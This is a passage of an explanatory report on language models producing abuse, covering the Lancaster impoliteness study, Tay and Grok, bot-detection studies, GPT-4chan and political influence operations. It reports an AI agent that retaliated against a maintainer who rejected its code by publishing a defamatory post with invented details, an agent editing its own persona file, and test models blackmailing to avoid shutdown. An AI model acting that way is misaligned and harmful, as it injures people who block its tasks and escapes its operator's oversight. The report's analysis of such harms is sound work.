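*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (Tantucci and Culpeper, 2026), a study from Lancaster University, examined whether ChatGPT also becomes ruder in a hostile conversation. The researchers used transcripts of five real arguments over parking spaces that people had filmed and uploaded to YouTube. At each point in an argument, they gave ChatGPT everything said so far and asked for the next speaker's most plausible response. They then compared its answer with what the person had actually said.

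They scored each turn for impoliteness with a formula:

score = 2 × (insulting constructions) + (impolite words) + (1 if the insult is aimed at "you") + (length, scaled)

Before the adjustment for length, "Idiot!" scores 3, with two points for the construction and one for the word. "You idiot!" scores 4. The formula measures how much explicit rudeness a turn contains, not how hurtful the turn is.

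The people were ruder than ChatGPT. Their turns scored about 0.5 points higher on average, and they used roughly three times as many impolite words. ChatGPT used sarcasm and other implied insults more often, in 27 percent of its turns compared with 9 percent of the human ones. When one man threatened another with violence, for example, ChatGPT mocked him as a tough guy, whereas the real reply was a string of obscenities. The scoring formula leaves out implied insults, which are not necessarily milder than explicit ones, so it may understate how offensive ChatGPT's replies were.

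ChatGPT's replies also became ruder as the arguments went on. The score rose by about 0.08 per turn, or one point over roughly 12 to 15 turns. The plausible range is 0.01 to 0.14 per turn, so a one-point rise could take anywhere from 7 to 100 turns. Late in the disputes, ChatGPT produced swearing, a personal insult and a threat to damage a car. In one case, it predicted a sarcastic outburst from a woman who had in fact politely asked someone to move.

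Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that the memory of a hostile conversation can override a model's safeguards. They call this the "AI moral dilemma" because developers train a model both to imitate people and to behave better than people often do. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* makes the stronger claim that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge".

The experiment doesn't support the claim about revenge, because nobody had insulted ChatGPT. The researchers asked it to predict what an angry person in a car park would say next, so it was at least partly simulating a quarrel, and a polite answer would often have been a bad prediction. People in such disputes get ruder as they go on, and ChatGPT was given the real transcript up to each point, so a model that was simply good at predicting arguments would have shown the same increase in rudeness. Some of ChatGPT's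 replies included requests to confirm that the material was for an academic project, which suggests that its safety training still had some effect.

The study does show that a realistic quarrel and a request to continue it can be enough to make a model produce threats and insults it usually avoids. This resembles the effect of persona instructions. To find out whether hostility gradually weakens safeguards, researchers would need to have people insult the chatbot directly over many turns and let it answer as itself.

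*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) comes closer to that test. Its chatbots held 553 conversations with people who had posted toxic comments online, and tried to get them to reflect on their behaviour. In the 150 conversations the researchers read closely, some users tried to manipulate or demean the chatbots, but the chatbots never responded with anger or frustration. But the typical conversation had only three messages from each side, too few to reveal a slow increase like the one in the Lancaster study.

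OpenAI responded that the Lancaster researchers had used GPT-4o, an old model that is no longer available. Desmarais, in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, also reports that the company says it has since made its models more reliable in long conversations. The reply is fair in that the results can't be assumed to apply to current models. But retiring a model doesn't show that its successors would do better, and the same test would be easy to run on a newer one.

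### How far does the comparison with Tay hold?

Journalists often compare Grok with Tay, and NPR did so in July 2025. The table sets Tay beside the three recent cases.

| | Tay, 2016 | Grok, July 2025 | Grok, March 2026 | ChatGPT in the Lancaster study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the words? | Users dictated many of them; Tay composed others | Grok, often in response to hostile posts | Grok | ChatGPT |
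| What did users act on? | A repeat function and possibly learning | Context, through threads and leading questions | A direct request | Context and a request to continue the quarrel |
| How apt was the output? | Copied text was exact; other tweets were often irrelevant or inconsistent | It followed the thread and answered follow-up questions, but misidentified a woman | It matched clubs with their own disasters, but repeated a false claim about Hillsborough | It usually suited the speaker and the dispute |
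| What fixed it? | Microsoft withdrew Tay | xAI paused Grok, removed instructions and rewrote others | X removed some posts; some requests stopped getting replies | OpenAI retired the model, though not as a documented fix |

Tay and Grok are most alike in the mistakes their companies made. By one account, Tay's repeat function was a leftover rule from an older chatbot library, and xAI blamed Grok's posts of July 2025 on leftover instructions. In both cases, the company put the chatbot in front of a large audience without noticing what the old material would do. Microsoft and Musk both emphasised manipulation by users early on, although the chatbot's design had made the abuse possible.

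The audience also behaved similarly. An offensive post from a company's official chatbot is funnier or more useful to a provocateur than the same words from an anonymous account, and each success encourages others to try. Users on 4chan organised around Tay, neo-Nazi accounts gathered around Grok, and the requests for "vulgar" posts spread as a trend. Some users still supply the words themselves. In August 2026, according to InternetUA (2026), users got Grok to repeat offensive claims about Musk that they had written.

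The comparison between Tay and Grok is weaker on learning. Whether users retrained Tay is disputed, but there is no sign that they retrained Grok during the 16 hours in July. A hostile thread influenced the replies in that thread, which required no change to the model's parameters. The "MechaHitler" meme outlasted its original threads through web search, so deleting the search result, or telling the model to ignore it, would solve that problem without retraining.

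Users could still literally teach Grok something if xAI trained it on their posts. In June 2025 Musk invited X users to send in "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements for training. Czopek found many falsehoods among the replies, including a claim that second-hand smoke does not exist. There is no evidence that these replies contributed to the posts in July. If xAI did use them, this would differ from the Tay story because xAI had asked for the material and could check it before training.

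The March 2026 case has the least in common with Tay. Users told Grok plainly what they wanted, and it wrote it, including details about each club that they had not needed to supply. They did not have to discover a hidden function or trick the model, and there may have been no safeguard to defeat. The case is closer to the HateBench tests in which models complied with ordinary negative requests.

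This difference affects which fixes work. Removing a repeat function stops users from making a chatbot repeat abusive text, and removing a bad instruction stops it from matching the tone of hateful threads. Neither change makes the model refuse a direct request for abuse. xAI's repairs in July 2025 may well have solved the problem the company had identified, but eight months later Grok was still writing abuse when users asked for it.

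## What do fluency and coherence change about automated abuse?

Modern language models write more naturally than early chatbots and stay on topic longer. In principle, this lets one person produce abuse that varies in wording, fits its target, continues through a long exchange, takes the form of a reasoned argument and appears in many languages. There is fairly good evidence that models can fit abuse to its target and vary the wording within small batches of messages. The evidence is thinner for long exchanges and for languages other than English, and researchers have barely tested hostile argument. Most of the studies measure how closely machine-written text resembles human text, not how much harm it does.

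### Varied wording

Software can find copied messages by comparing short sequences of words. The message "Your review of the film was lazy and you should quit" has eleven words, which form nine overlapping three-word sequences, from "your review of" to "you should quit". Changing "film" to "book" alters the three sequences that contain the word and leaves six intact. The two messages share six of their twelve distinct sequences, so they still look like copies. A full paraphrase, such as "Nobody this careless ought to be writing about cinema", makes much the same attack but shares no three-word sequence with the original.

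Before language models, people could produce a thousand variants of a message by swapping words in a template, but the variants overlapped heavily. Writing real paraphrases took a person's time, and a language model removes most of that work. Paraphrasing does not necessarily get a message past detectors of hateful content, because they check for hostility rather than copying.

The variety of a model's text has limits, however. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 1,186 real X users who had posted about the 2024 US election. The models answered the same posts as the users. The researchers measured variety by dividing the logarithm of the number of different words by the logarithm of the total number of words. A sample of 100 words with 80 different ones scores about 0.95, and a sample of 10,000 words with 2,000 different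 ones scores about 0.83. The score falls as a sample grows, so only samples of similar size are comparable.

The models' vocabulary tended to be more varied than the users' in small samples, especially in partisan replies, but was less varied in large ones. Someone who reads a few replies may therefore think different people wrote them, while a platform that can examine thousands would see the same words recurring. New themes also became rare in HarmProfile's long run on hate speech.

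The models also overused certain symbols. About 13 percent of the users' posts contained an emoji and 4 percent a hashtag, whereas over 49 percent of Mistral's replies contained such markers. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji almost 20 times as often as the people it was imitating. Giving the models samples of a user's earlier posts brought the variety of their vocabulary closer to that of humans but made the overuse of symbols worse.

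### Relevance to the target

An insult that mentions something its target did yesterday may be harder to dismiss than a generic one. The most direct evidence that models can keep abuse relevant comes from *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026), which compared cyberbullying chats written by GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 70B with chats in which teenagers role-played bullies, victims and supporters. Both sets used the same four situations, including one in which a shy boy invites his classmates to watch him dance in a ballet.

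Three reviewers rated how well excerpts fitted the situation on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them. The teenagers' chats averaged 4.73, Grok's 4.94, Llama's 4.74 and GPT-4o's 4.57. The models' chats therefore fitted the situation about as well as the teenagers' did, although the researchers had described it to the models in advance.

Replying to a stranger's post as a particular person would is harder. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models imitate specific users by writing one-sentence replies to real messages from X, Bluesky and Reddit. They then compared each reply with what the user had actually written, scoring similarity in meaning from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (nearly identical). The typical score was about 0.2 on X and 0.3 on Bluesky.

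Those low scores don't show that the replies were irrelevant, because two people can write quite different but relevant replies to the same post. The scores measure how well a model predicts one person's reply, and a harasser doesn't need to predict it.

Pagan and colleagues consider their most important finding to be a trade-off between sounding human and saying what a particular person would have said. They had each model write 20 replies to a message, then picked the one closest in meaning to the user's real reply and the one a classifier rated most human. The two picks coincided 5 to 10 percent of the time, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. This is a serious problem for social scientists who want to simulate real users, but it matters little to someone generating insults, which only need to be believable.

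A model still needs information about the target. A user can supply it, or an agent can search for it, as the agent that attacked the software developer Scott Shambaugh did. Fluency doesn't guarantee that the information is right. When Grok linked a stranger to an offensive account in July 2025, the false claim read as smoothly as a true one would have.

### Does machine-written hostility sound human?

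Pagan and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish the models' replies from human ones, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. When the models had only a description of the user to imitate, the classifier was at least 85 percent accurate for every model on every platform. The researchers then tried to make the replies more convincing by adding examples of the user's writing, related earlier posts and further training, and by picking the most human-looking of 20 candidates. Accuracy fell to between 70 and 80 percent.

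Examples and earlier posts helped consistently, but descriptions of the user did not, and further training had mixed effects. A model seems to learn more about how a person writes from ten of their posts than from a summary of their personality.

To find out what distinguished the models' replies from human ones, the researchers trained a second classifier on features that people can interpret, such as word length, emoji count and toxicity score. Toxicity was among the strongest indicators on all three platforms. The models' replies had consistently lower toxicity scores than the human replies, according to the news report *Being too nice online is a dead giveaway for AI bots*.

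People find it harder to tell generated comments from real ones. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), participants saw a real Reddit discussion next to a simulated one and had to pick the real one. GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B wrote the simulated comments, matching the number, order and approximate length of the originals. The 203 participants whose answers counted chose wrongly 39 percent of the time. They were right 66 percent of the time when GPT-4o wrote the comments but only 56 percent when Llama did, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

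The most successful participants relied largely on style. They described the simulated comments as too formal and polite, or noticed the lack of sarcasm, slang and swearing. Fewer than 2 percent mentioned replies that did not fit the context, which is further evidence that relevance is not the models' main weakness.

Nudo and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. Their models wrote very little toxic text when given only a user's political leaning. When given 30 of the user's posts, they wrote more, and the share of toxic replies from Google's Gemini and Gemma exceeded the users' own share of about 5 percent.

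The researchers also ranked each simulated reply by toxicity against the 30 posts given to the model. A reply at least as toxic as 27 of them was at the 90th percentile. A model that reproduced a user's normal range would average around the 50th, but nearly all the models averaged higher. Replies from the smaller Google model often matched or exceeded the most toxic post in the sample. The researchers call this "generative exaggeration" because the models amplified a person's most conspicuous traits.

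These findings are compatible, even though people were 61 percent accurate and software was 70 to 80 percent accurate. A classifier trained on thousands of replies can exploit small average differences that a person looking at a single pair will miss. The two groups also judged different material. The Reddit discussions were about subjects such as food, health and sport, where a shortage of hostility is less noticeable than in the political arguments that made up much of the other data.

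The instructions also differed. Safety training makes a model's default style mild, which explains the politeness that Pagan and colleagues found and the low toxicity of models given only a user's politics. Other research on context has shown that a sample of angry posts makes angry continuations more likely. Such a sample can also make a model angrier than the person it is copying. Pagan and colleagues supplied examples too, and toxicity still helped identify the models' text. But a classifier can use toxicity that is either too high or too low, so that result alone does not establish whether every model was still too polite after optimisation.

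Finally, overshooting is relative to the usual range of each user's posts, so a simulation of a normally courteous user can overshoot without writing anything a stranger would call abusive. Some of the excess may also come from the task, since people may be ruder when answering a political opponent than in their other posts.

Eight of Pagan and colleagues' nine models were small, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, was no more convincing than the smaller Llama models, but one comparison within a model family from 2024 is weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026. Larger models have done better in live conversation. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 56 percent of the time when the models were told to play a persona. Both did much worse without the persona.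 The test did not involve abuse, so it is evidence only of general fluency.

Among the small models, base models were harder to distinguish from people than instruction-tuned versions. Base models have also had no safety training, so the models that imitate people best may be the least likely to refuse to write abuse.

### Persistence over many turns

A single insult requires little coherence, but to keep up an attack over dozens of messages, a writer has to remember who said what and respond to it. The chats that Kazemi and colleagues studied come closest to testing this. Each machine-written chat had eleven fictional teenagers: a victim, two bullies and four supporters for each side. The models' chats averaged between 83 and 119 messages, compared with about 219 for chats by real teenagers.

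The models kept the roles distinct but simplified them. In the teenagers' chats, apologies or self-defence made up about half of the victims' messages and a quarter of their supporters' messages. In Grok's chats, they made up 77 and 99 percent, respectively. The teenagers who supported the victim joked in about 5 percent of their messages, while machine-written supporters almost never joked. The machine-written bullies also addressed people as "you" less often than the teenagers playing bullies did.

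None of the models reproduced how hostility rises and falls in the teenagers' chats. The teenagers' average toxicity was highest near the beginning and again around the middle, at about 0.26, and fell to 0.13 by the end. The patterns in GPT-4o's and Llama's chats correlated moderately with this (0.55 and 0.49), while Grok's tended to move in the opposite direction (−0.33). With each chat divided into 20 segments, Llama's toxicity typically differed from the teenagers' by only about 0.05. GPT-4o was much too mild throughout, with a typical difference of 0.17, and Grok was much too toxic, with a difference of 0.20. The human pattern is uncertain because it comes from ten chats.

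The reviewers nevertheless rated Llama's excerpts about as plausible as the teenagers', with averages of 4.36 and 4.38 out of 5. They saw no cyberbullying in a third of GPT-4o's excerpts. Each excerpt was only 20 messages long, so the reviewers could not judge whether a whole chat developed convincingly.

A more basic limitation is that the model writes every part of the chat, so it also decides how the victim responds. It never has to deal with a real person who argues back, ignores it or says something unexpected. The study therefore shows that a model can script a long bullying episode, which is easier than carrying one out.

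In the Reddit experiment, a fresh copy of the model was given all the earlier comments before writing each new one. Bouleimen and colleagues expected longer discussions to be easier to recognise as artificial, since they give a model more chances to contradict itself. But the number of comments, which ranged from 1 to 16, had no clear overall effect. Participants did best with 8 comments and performed close to chance with 16, perhaps because they got tired. This suggests that generated discussions stay coherent over a short thread, at least when nobody is trying to disrupt them.

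Measuring how abuse develops over a conversation is also difficult. Researchers increasingly use language models to label toxic comments, and *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that these models tend to mistake the word "you" for hostility. People use "you" more as a discussion goes on because they are answering each other. Among news comments that human raters considered non-toxic, "you" or a similar word appeared in 23 percent of those that opened a thread and 61 percent of those at least six replies down.

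Haiku, one of the models tested, wrongly flagged more comments the deeper they were in a thread. This increase disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the use of "you". If a model labels the data, an apparent rise in abuse over many turns could therefore be partly labelling error. Kazemi and colleagues measured toxicity with an older kind of classifier, so this finding does not directly undermine their results.

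### Hostility as reasoned argument

Fluency should matter most for polite but inflammatory text, such as the post about the village floodlights, because an argument needs more grammar than a string of insults. Toxicity scores largely miss such text, so the finding that models are politer than people is only partly reassuring. In the Lancaster study of parking disputes, ChatGPT swore less than the real drivers but used more implied insults.

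The simulations of political users provide little evidence of reasoned hostility. When given samples of users' posts, the models became more partisan than the users. When DeepSeek imitated politically neutral users, the neutral share of its replies fell from 71 to 13 percent once it had seen their posts. Many of the replies relied on slogans and hashtags instead of reasons. However, the replies had little room for an argument, because Nudo and colleagues limited them to 100 characters and Pagan and colleagues asked for a single sentence.

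*Unauthorised AI Bots on Reddit are Eroding Sociality* (2025) describes how researchers from the University of Zurich posted machine-written comments, without disclosing their origin, on a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. Some of the comments were posted under false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

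The comment attributed to a Black man shows how an invented identity can strengthen a divisive argument. Readers may take criticism of a movement more seriously from someone it claims to represent, and they cannot easily check who is writing. Opposing a political movement is not abuse, though, and the researchers were studying persuasion, not hostility. The episode shows that a model can argue a contentious position in character, but not how well it can make contempt for a group sound reasonable.

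In a 2024 study by Aharoni and colleagues, summarised by the British Psychological Society, people found a model's reasoning about ordinary moral questions more convincing than other people's. This gives some reason for concern, but the model's advantage may exist because models tend to give answers that most people already accept. If so, it might disappear when a model argues for something most readers find repugnant, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

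### Many languages

A person who speaks only English can now ask a language model for text in dozens of languages, which was previously difficult without a translator. The result may not sound natural to native speakers. GPT-3 made more grammatical errors in hateful Russian than in hateful English, but that model dates from 2020.

Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, studied political replies on X in English and German. They used two versions of one small open-weight model, Qwen3 8B. Each version received three of a user's earlier replies and then answered a new post. The second version had also been trained further on 5,000 real exchanges in the relevant language.

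A classifier then labelled each reply as human, ordinary model or retrained model. Its score for each group, from 0 to 1, combines the share of the group's texts it found with how often it was right when it assigned a text to that group. With the best combination of features, it scored 0.83 in German and 0.80 in English for the ordinary model, but only 0.69 and 0.64 for the retrained model. Further training on real posts therefore made the text harder to recognise in both languages. The ordinary model used more complex sentences than people did, and its English replies were more positive.

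This is evidence that a small model can write passable political replies in German as well as English. It doesn't show that one language is easier to imitate than the other, because the two sets of posts came from different debates. The researchers did not ask for abuse, and both languages are well represented on the web. For languages with less training text, such as Amharic, the available evidence covers only recognising hate speech, which small models did poorly. A model that cannot recognise an insult in Amharic may also be unable to write a convincing one, but this would need testing because recognising and writing are different tasks.

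### Do readers and targets react differently?

All this evidence concerns the text itself. To find out whether machine-written abuse hurts people more or less than human abuse, researchers would need to show them comparable messages from both sources, without revealing which was which, and measure their reactions. A similar experiment could test whether hostile posts by models persuade bystanders more than those by humans. A search found no such experiments, so both effects remain unmeasured.

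The nearest study is a bachelor's thesis, Ludlage's *Does it matter who is rude?* (2026). She had 104 people chat for about four minutes with GPT-5-mini, which was either polite or rude, and told half of them that they were talking to another participant and half that they were talking to a chatbot. Rudeness made people irritated and angry, but whether they believed their partner was a person or a chatbot made no significant difference.

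The experiment shows that a model can upset people even when they know it is a machine. It does not show whether a human writer would have upset them more, because the model wrote all the messages. The rudeness was mild, with no slurs or threats. Participants had volunteered for a short study with a stranger, which is a different experience from being threatened by someone who might know where they live. With about 26 people in each of the four groups, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the label.

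Research on supportive messages suggests that people's reactions can depend on whether they think a person or an AI is the source. According to *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, Anat Perry and colleagues found that people tended to reject emotional support from a chatbot unless the researchers falsely told them it came from a human. In six studies with 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people worried less about being judged after receiving support from an AI than from a person. If the same holds for abuse, an insult may hurt less when the target knows that no person meant it.

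That is only an analogy, since people may react differently to contempt than to sympathy. A harasser is also unlikely to reveal that a model wrote the messages. Even a target who finds out may reasonably conclude that the hostility comes from a person who singled them out and used a model to write the abuse.

There is slightly more evidence about how audiences respond. Migliarini and colleagues found that people's posts on X consistently drew more engagement than Grok's replies. But Grok's account is widely known to be a chatbot, and most of its replies are not hostile, so the result may not apply to abuse from an account that looks human. Engagement is also a poor measure of persuasion, because people often reply to a post to disagree with it.

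## Has automated abuse happened outside the laboratory?

People have been publishing abusive and divisive posts written by language models since at least 2022. That year, a YouTuber's bots posted tens of thousands of messages on a message board known for hateful posts. In 2026, an AI agent attacked a software developer by name, and OpenAI reported on political operations that had used ChatGPT to write comments for fake accounts. These cases, along with the posts that users got Grok to write, show that automated abuse happens outside the laboratory, but nobody knows how common it is.

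### What researchers expected and what OpenAI saw

In 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tested whether GPT-3 could write material for disinformation campaigns. Its report, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, covers six tasks, including writing varied short messages on a theme and rewriting news articles from a new point of view.

The task closest to inflammatory text was "narrative wedging", sending members of a racial, religious or other group messages designed to deepen divisions or provoke some action. A person working with GPT-3 could produce credible messages like this in minutes. GPT-3 also used stereotypes and racist language, which CSET found particularly worrying. It tended to lose focus and adopt extreme views, but CSET thought these faults mattered less in disinformation than in other writing.

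CSET also measured whether messages changed people's minds, but on foreign policy rather than hostility between groups. After survey participants read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the share who opposed sanctions on China doubled. This is evidence that machine-written text can persuade, but it doesn't show that the wedging messages would have made anyone hate another group.

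CSET's researchers expected GPT-3 to help propagandists rather than replace them. Russia's effort to influence the 2016 US election had employed hundreds of people, many of them at the Internet Research Agency. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes CSET's finding that no existing autonomous system could replace the whole agency. CSET described a flood of automated divisive text as plausible but not inevitable.

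Other forecasts depended on who would have access to the technology. In 2020, McGuffie and Newhouse worried most about unregulated copies of GPT-3. In January 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* asked when easy-to-use tools would let propagandists without technical skills rely on language models. OpenAI had released such a tool, ChatGPT, a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malicious software, but the misuse it found among its customers was much more varied, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

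The racist role-play was probably the earliest abusive use of GPT-3 that OpenAI detected in any quantity, but OpenAI gives no figures for it and doesn't report whether users published the text. Private text can be hateful without reaching the people it demeans, so these cases weren't necessarily abuse of other people.

OpenAI had also misjudged how the length of a text affects the risk of misuse. Earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand, so the company limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk. The operations it later uncovered used both short comments and long articles.

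### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, created GPT-4chan in 2022. He retrained GPT-J, an open-weight model, on 134.5 million posts from three and a half years of 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a centre of racism and conspiracy theories. According to The Next Web's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan pol automates bigotry at scale*, he also built the board's thread structure into the system so the model could reply to other people's messages.

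Hostility was the normal style of the training text, so Kilcher did not need persona instructions or a way around safety training. He then connected the model to software that posted on the same board. His first bot ran for about 48 hours under the flag of the Seychelles. Nine more bots joined it for the last 24 hours, and in that time the ten posted more than 15,000 replies, or about one a minute each. These made up a little over a tenth of all posts on the board that day. Kilcher later ran an upgraded version for another day, which brought the total to more than 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads.

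Users soon noticed the account from the Seychelles because it seemed to be in every thread. They discussed who was behind it, and some suspected a government agent or a team of people. Mellor (2022) reports in *This breaches every principle of human research ethics* that the account's many empty replies gave it away. Real users sometimes reply with a picture and no text, and the model had learned to leave the text blank but could not attach a picture.

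The wording alone did not settle whether the account was a bot. Some users argued that it could not be, because it didn't respond like one. According to Kilcher, most users never realised that the other nine bots existed. After he switched them all off, people on the board kept accusing one another of being bots.

Kilcher was pleased that the model could respond to context and discuss events more recent than its training data. He also told The Verge, in a message quoted by The Gradient (2022), that the bot made "somewhat incoherent statements" about itself. These descriptions are compatible because a bot that writes a few lines in each of thousands of threads rarely has to be consistent. The board was also an unusually easy place to pass as human because its users were anonymous, expected extreme language, and could post without an account.

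### The dispute over releasing the model

Kilcher published the trained model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, along with code for running it and a website where anyone could try it. He did not publish the software that posted to 4chan. People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face restricted access to it and then removed it. By then, several people had posted copies elsewhere.

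Critics raised two objections, the first to the experiment on 4chan. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, pointed out that Kilcher had exposed people to 30,000 discriminatory comments without their knowledge or consent. Some of those people were probably minors or members of the groups under attack. Kilcher called the project a prank and replied that users of that board expect bots and very bad language.

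The second objection was to the model's release. Kilcher asked critics for a concrete instance of harm that the model had caused and that an existing model or a simple script could not have. The Gradient's article compares this to publishing a kit for spreading malicious software and pointing out a few days later that nobody has been hurt yet. Another critic compared the posts to air pollution, which harms people even when nobody can trace an illness to a particular chimney.

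The pollution comparison is a fair answer to the demand for a named victim. It is less effective against Kilcher's other argument, that the model added little to what people could already do. The board was producing around 150,000 posts a day, nearly all of them presumably by humans, so its readers already saw plenty of hate speech. But the release saved other people the work of retraining a model. Kilcher's best point was that most websites require users to log in, which his posting method could not handle, and that even 4chan had eventually blocked him.

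Kilcher also argued that the model was useful for research. Researchers had already trained similar models to produce examples for hate speech detectors but, according to The Gradient, had not released them. Kilcher could have asked interested researchers to email him, as he did for the records of the bots' conversations. That would have preserved most of the benefit with much less risk. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* reports that hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed an open letter, led by the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich, against the deployment.

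After criticising the project, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. The messages, the clearest case in this episode of a named person suffering abuse, appear to have come from people rather than bots.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to the project. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate a computer with little supervision. Shambaugh rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in any contribution. The project had also reserved this task for beginners.

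The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had researched his past contributions and searched the internet for his personal information. It accused him of prejudice against AI, insecurity and fear of competition, and it presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) notes that the agent then linked to the post in the discussion of the rejected code, where Shambaugh and his colleagues would see it.

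The post contained no slurs or threats, and much of it was framed as an argument about fairness, so a toxicity classifier might not have flagged it. The agent later apologised, but the post stayed online.

Shambaugh compared the attack with laboratory tests in which Anthropic's models used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had called those scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. The comparison is only partly apt, because the agent put public pressure on a person who was blocking its task but did not blackmail him. It published its accusations immediately and did not threaten to reveal anything.

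#### How far did the agent act alone?

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. In a statement reproduced by Shambaugh, the operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find projects, fix errors, answer comments and blog frequently about its work. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told it to "act more professional".

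The operator also shared the long instruction file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back against bullying, champion free speech and not be an "asshole". It contained no request for abuse and none of the usual tricks for getting around safety training. Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary it was.

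The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written part of its own persona instruction. It had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and might have picked up some of its attitudes there.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His main evidence was a record of the account's public activity, which he compiled with a reader's help. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours into that period. The agent also produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them.

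This record is strong evidence that software carried out the attack, but much weaker evidence about whose idea it was, because the operator could have sent a one-line instruction that left no public trace. The operator's statement doesn't settle this, because it comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their role, and nobody has published the private logs that could confirm it. However, the agent's apology and the lack of further attacks don't fit well with an operator who wanted to cause trouble.

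Even if the operator's account is accurate, the agent did not act entirely alone, because a person had given it a blog, a combative personality and standing permission to reply without review. But if the 75 percent estimate is right, no person decided to attack Shambaugh. That would be a new kind of case, since in the other episodes people wanted the abuse or deliberately built a system to produce it.

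Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy matters little to potential victims, because a person could easily order the same attack. This is reasonable as a view of the danger from malicious users, but autonomy matters a great deal for estimating how often such attacks will happen. Accidental attacks could come from any poorly supervised agent, not only those with hostile owners.

It is unclear which model wrote the post. The operator switched between several models from different companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh believed that ChatGPT and Claude, when used through their own websites, would refuse a direct request for such a post. They might, but the agent may never have received a direct request.

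#### What did the attack achieve?

The maintainers did not accept the agent's code and later decided that the improvement was not worth making. Shambaugh first called the attack "ineffectual" but soon changed his mind. He reported in a later post that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the original discussion.

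That figure is his impression from comments he happened to see, and some commenters may have been joking or may have been bots. It still suggests that the post persuaded some people who read only one side. Shambaugh was unusually well placed to answer the post. He recognised at once that its author was an agent, so he did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might hurt him, and he spent hours that day writing his reply.

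The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It later admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them, and withdrew the article. The quotations were not abusive, but they added to the invented material about him in the public record.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator apologised for any personal harm. The operator has not explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it is no longer active on GitHub, where it had submitted its code.

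### Political operations

OpenAI regularly publishes reports on accounts it has banned for misuse. Its investigators can see what a user asked ChatGPT to write and then search for the same text online. This lets them connect a request with the audience for the resulting text, which outside researchers can rarely do. Most of the political operations in these reports produced propaganda rather than abuse, but some included harassment or divisive comments.

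OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese actor that used ChatGPT to write social media comments, as well as long Spanish-language articles that denigrated the United States. Mainstream news outlets in Latin America published the articles, which would have reached readers who might never have seen a comment from an unknown account.

#### Comments about an alleged cult leader

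The operation that OpenAI calls "Trolling Stone" concerned Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), people in several countries used ChatGPT to write Spanish comments that defended him and attacked the Argentine legal system. After Rolling Stone's Argentine edition published an unflattering article about him, they also posted criticism of the magazine under its posts about music.

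The organisers required 20 posts a day from each fake account. Most of the comments appeared under articles the operation had generated itself, so the accounts were largely interacting with one another. The operation's Facebook pages usually had a few hundred followers, and a typical post attracted fewer than ten likes, comments or shares. Some of its articles appeared on regional news sites, though OpenAI could not establish how they got there.

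#### One prompt, six audiences

The same report describes another case that comes close to a natural experiment. A user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with a large following, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

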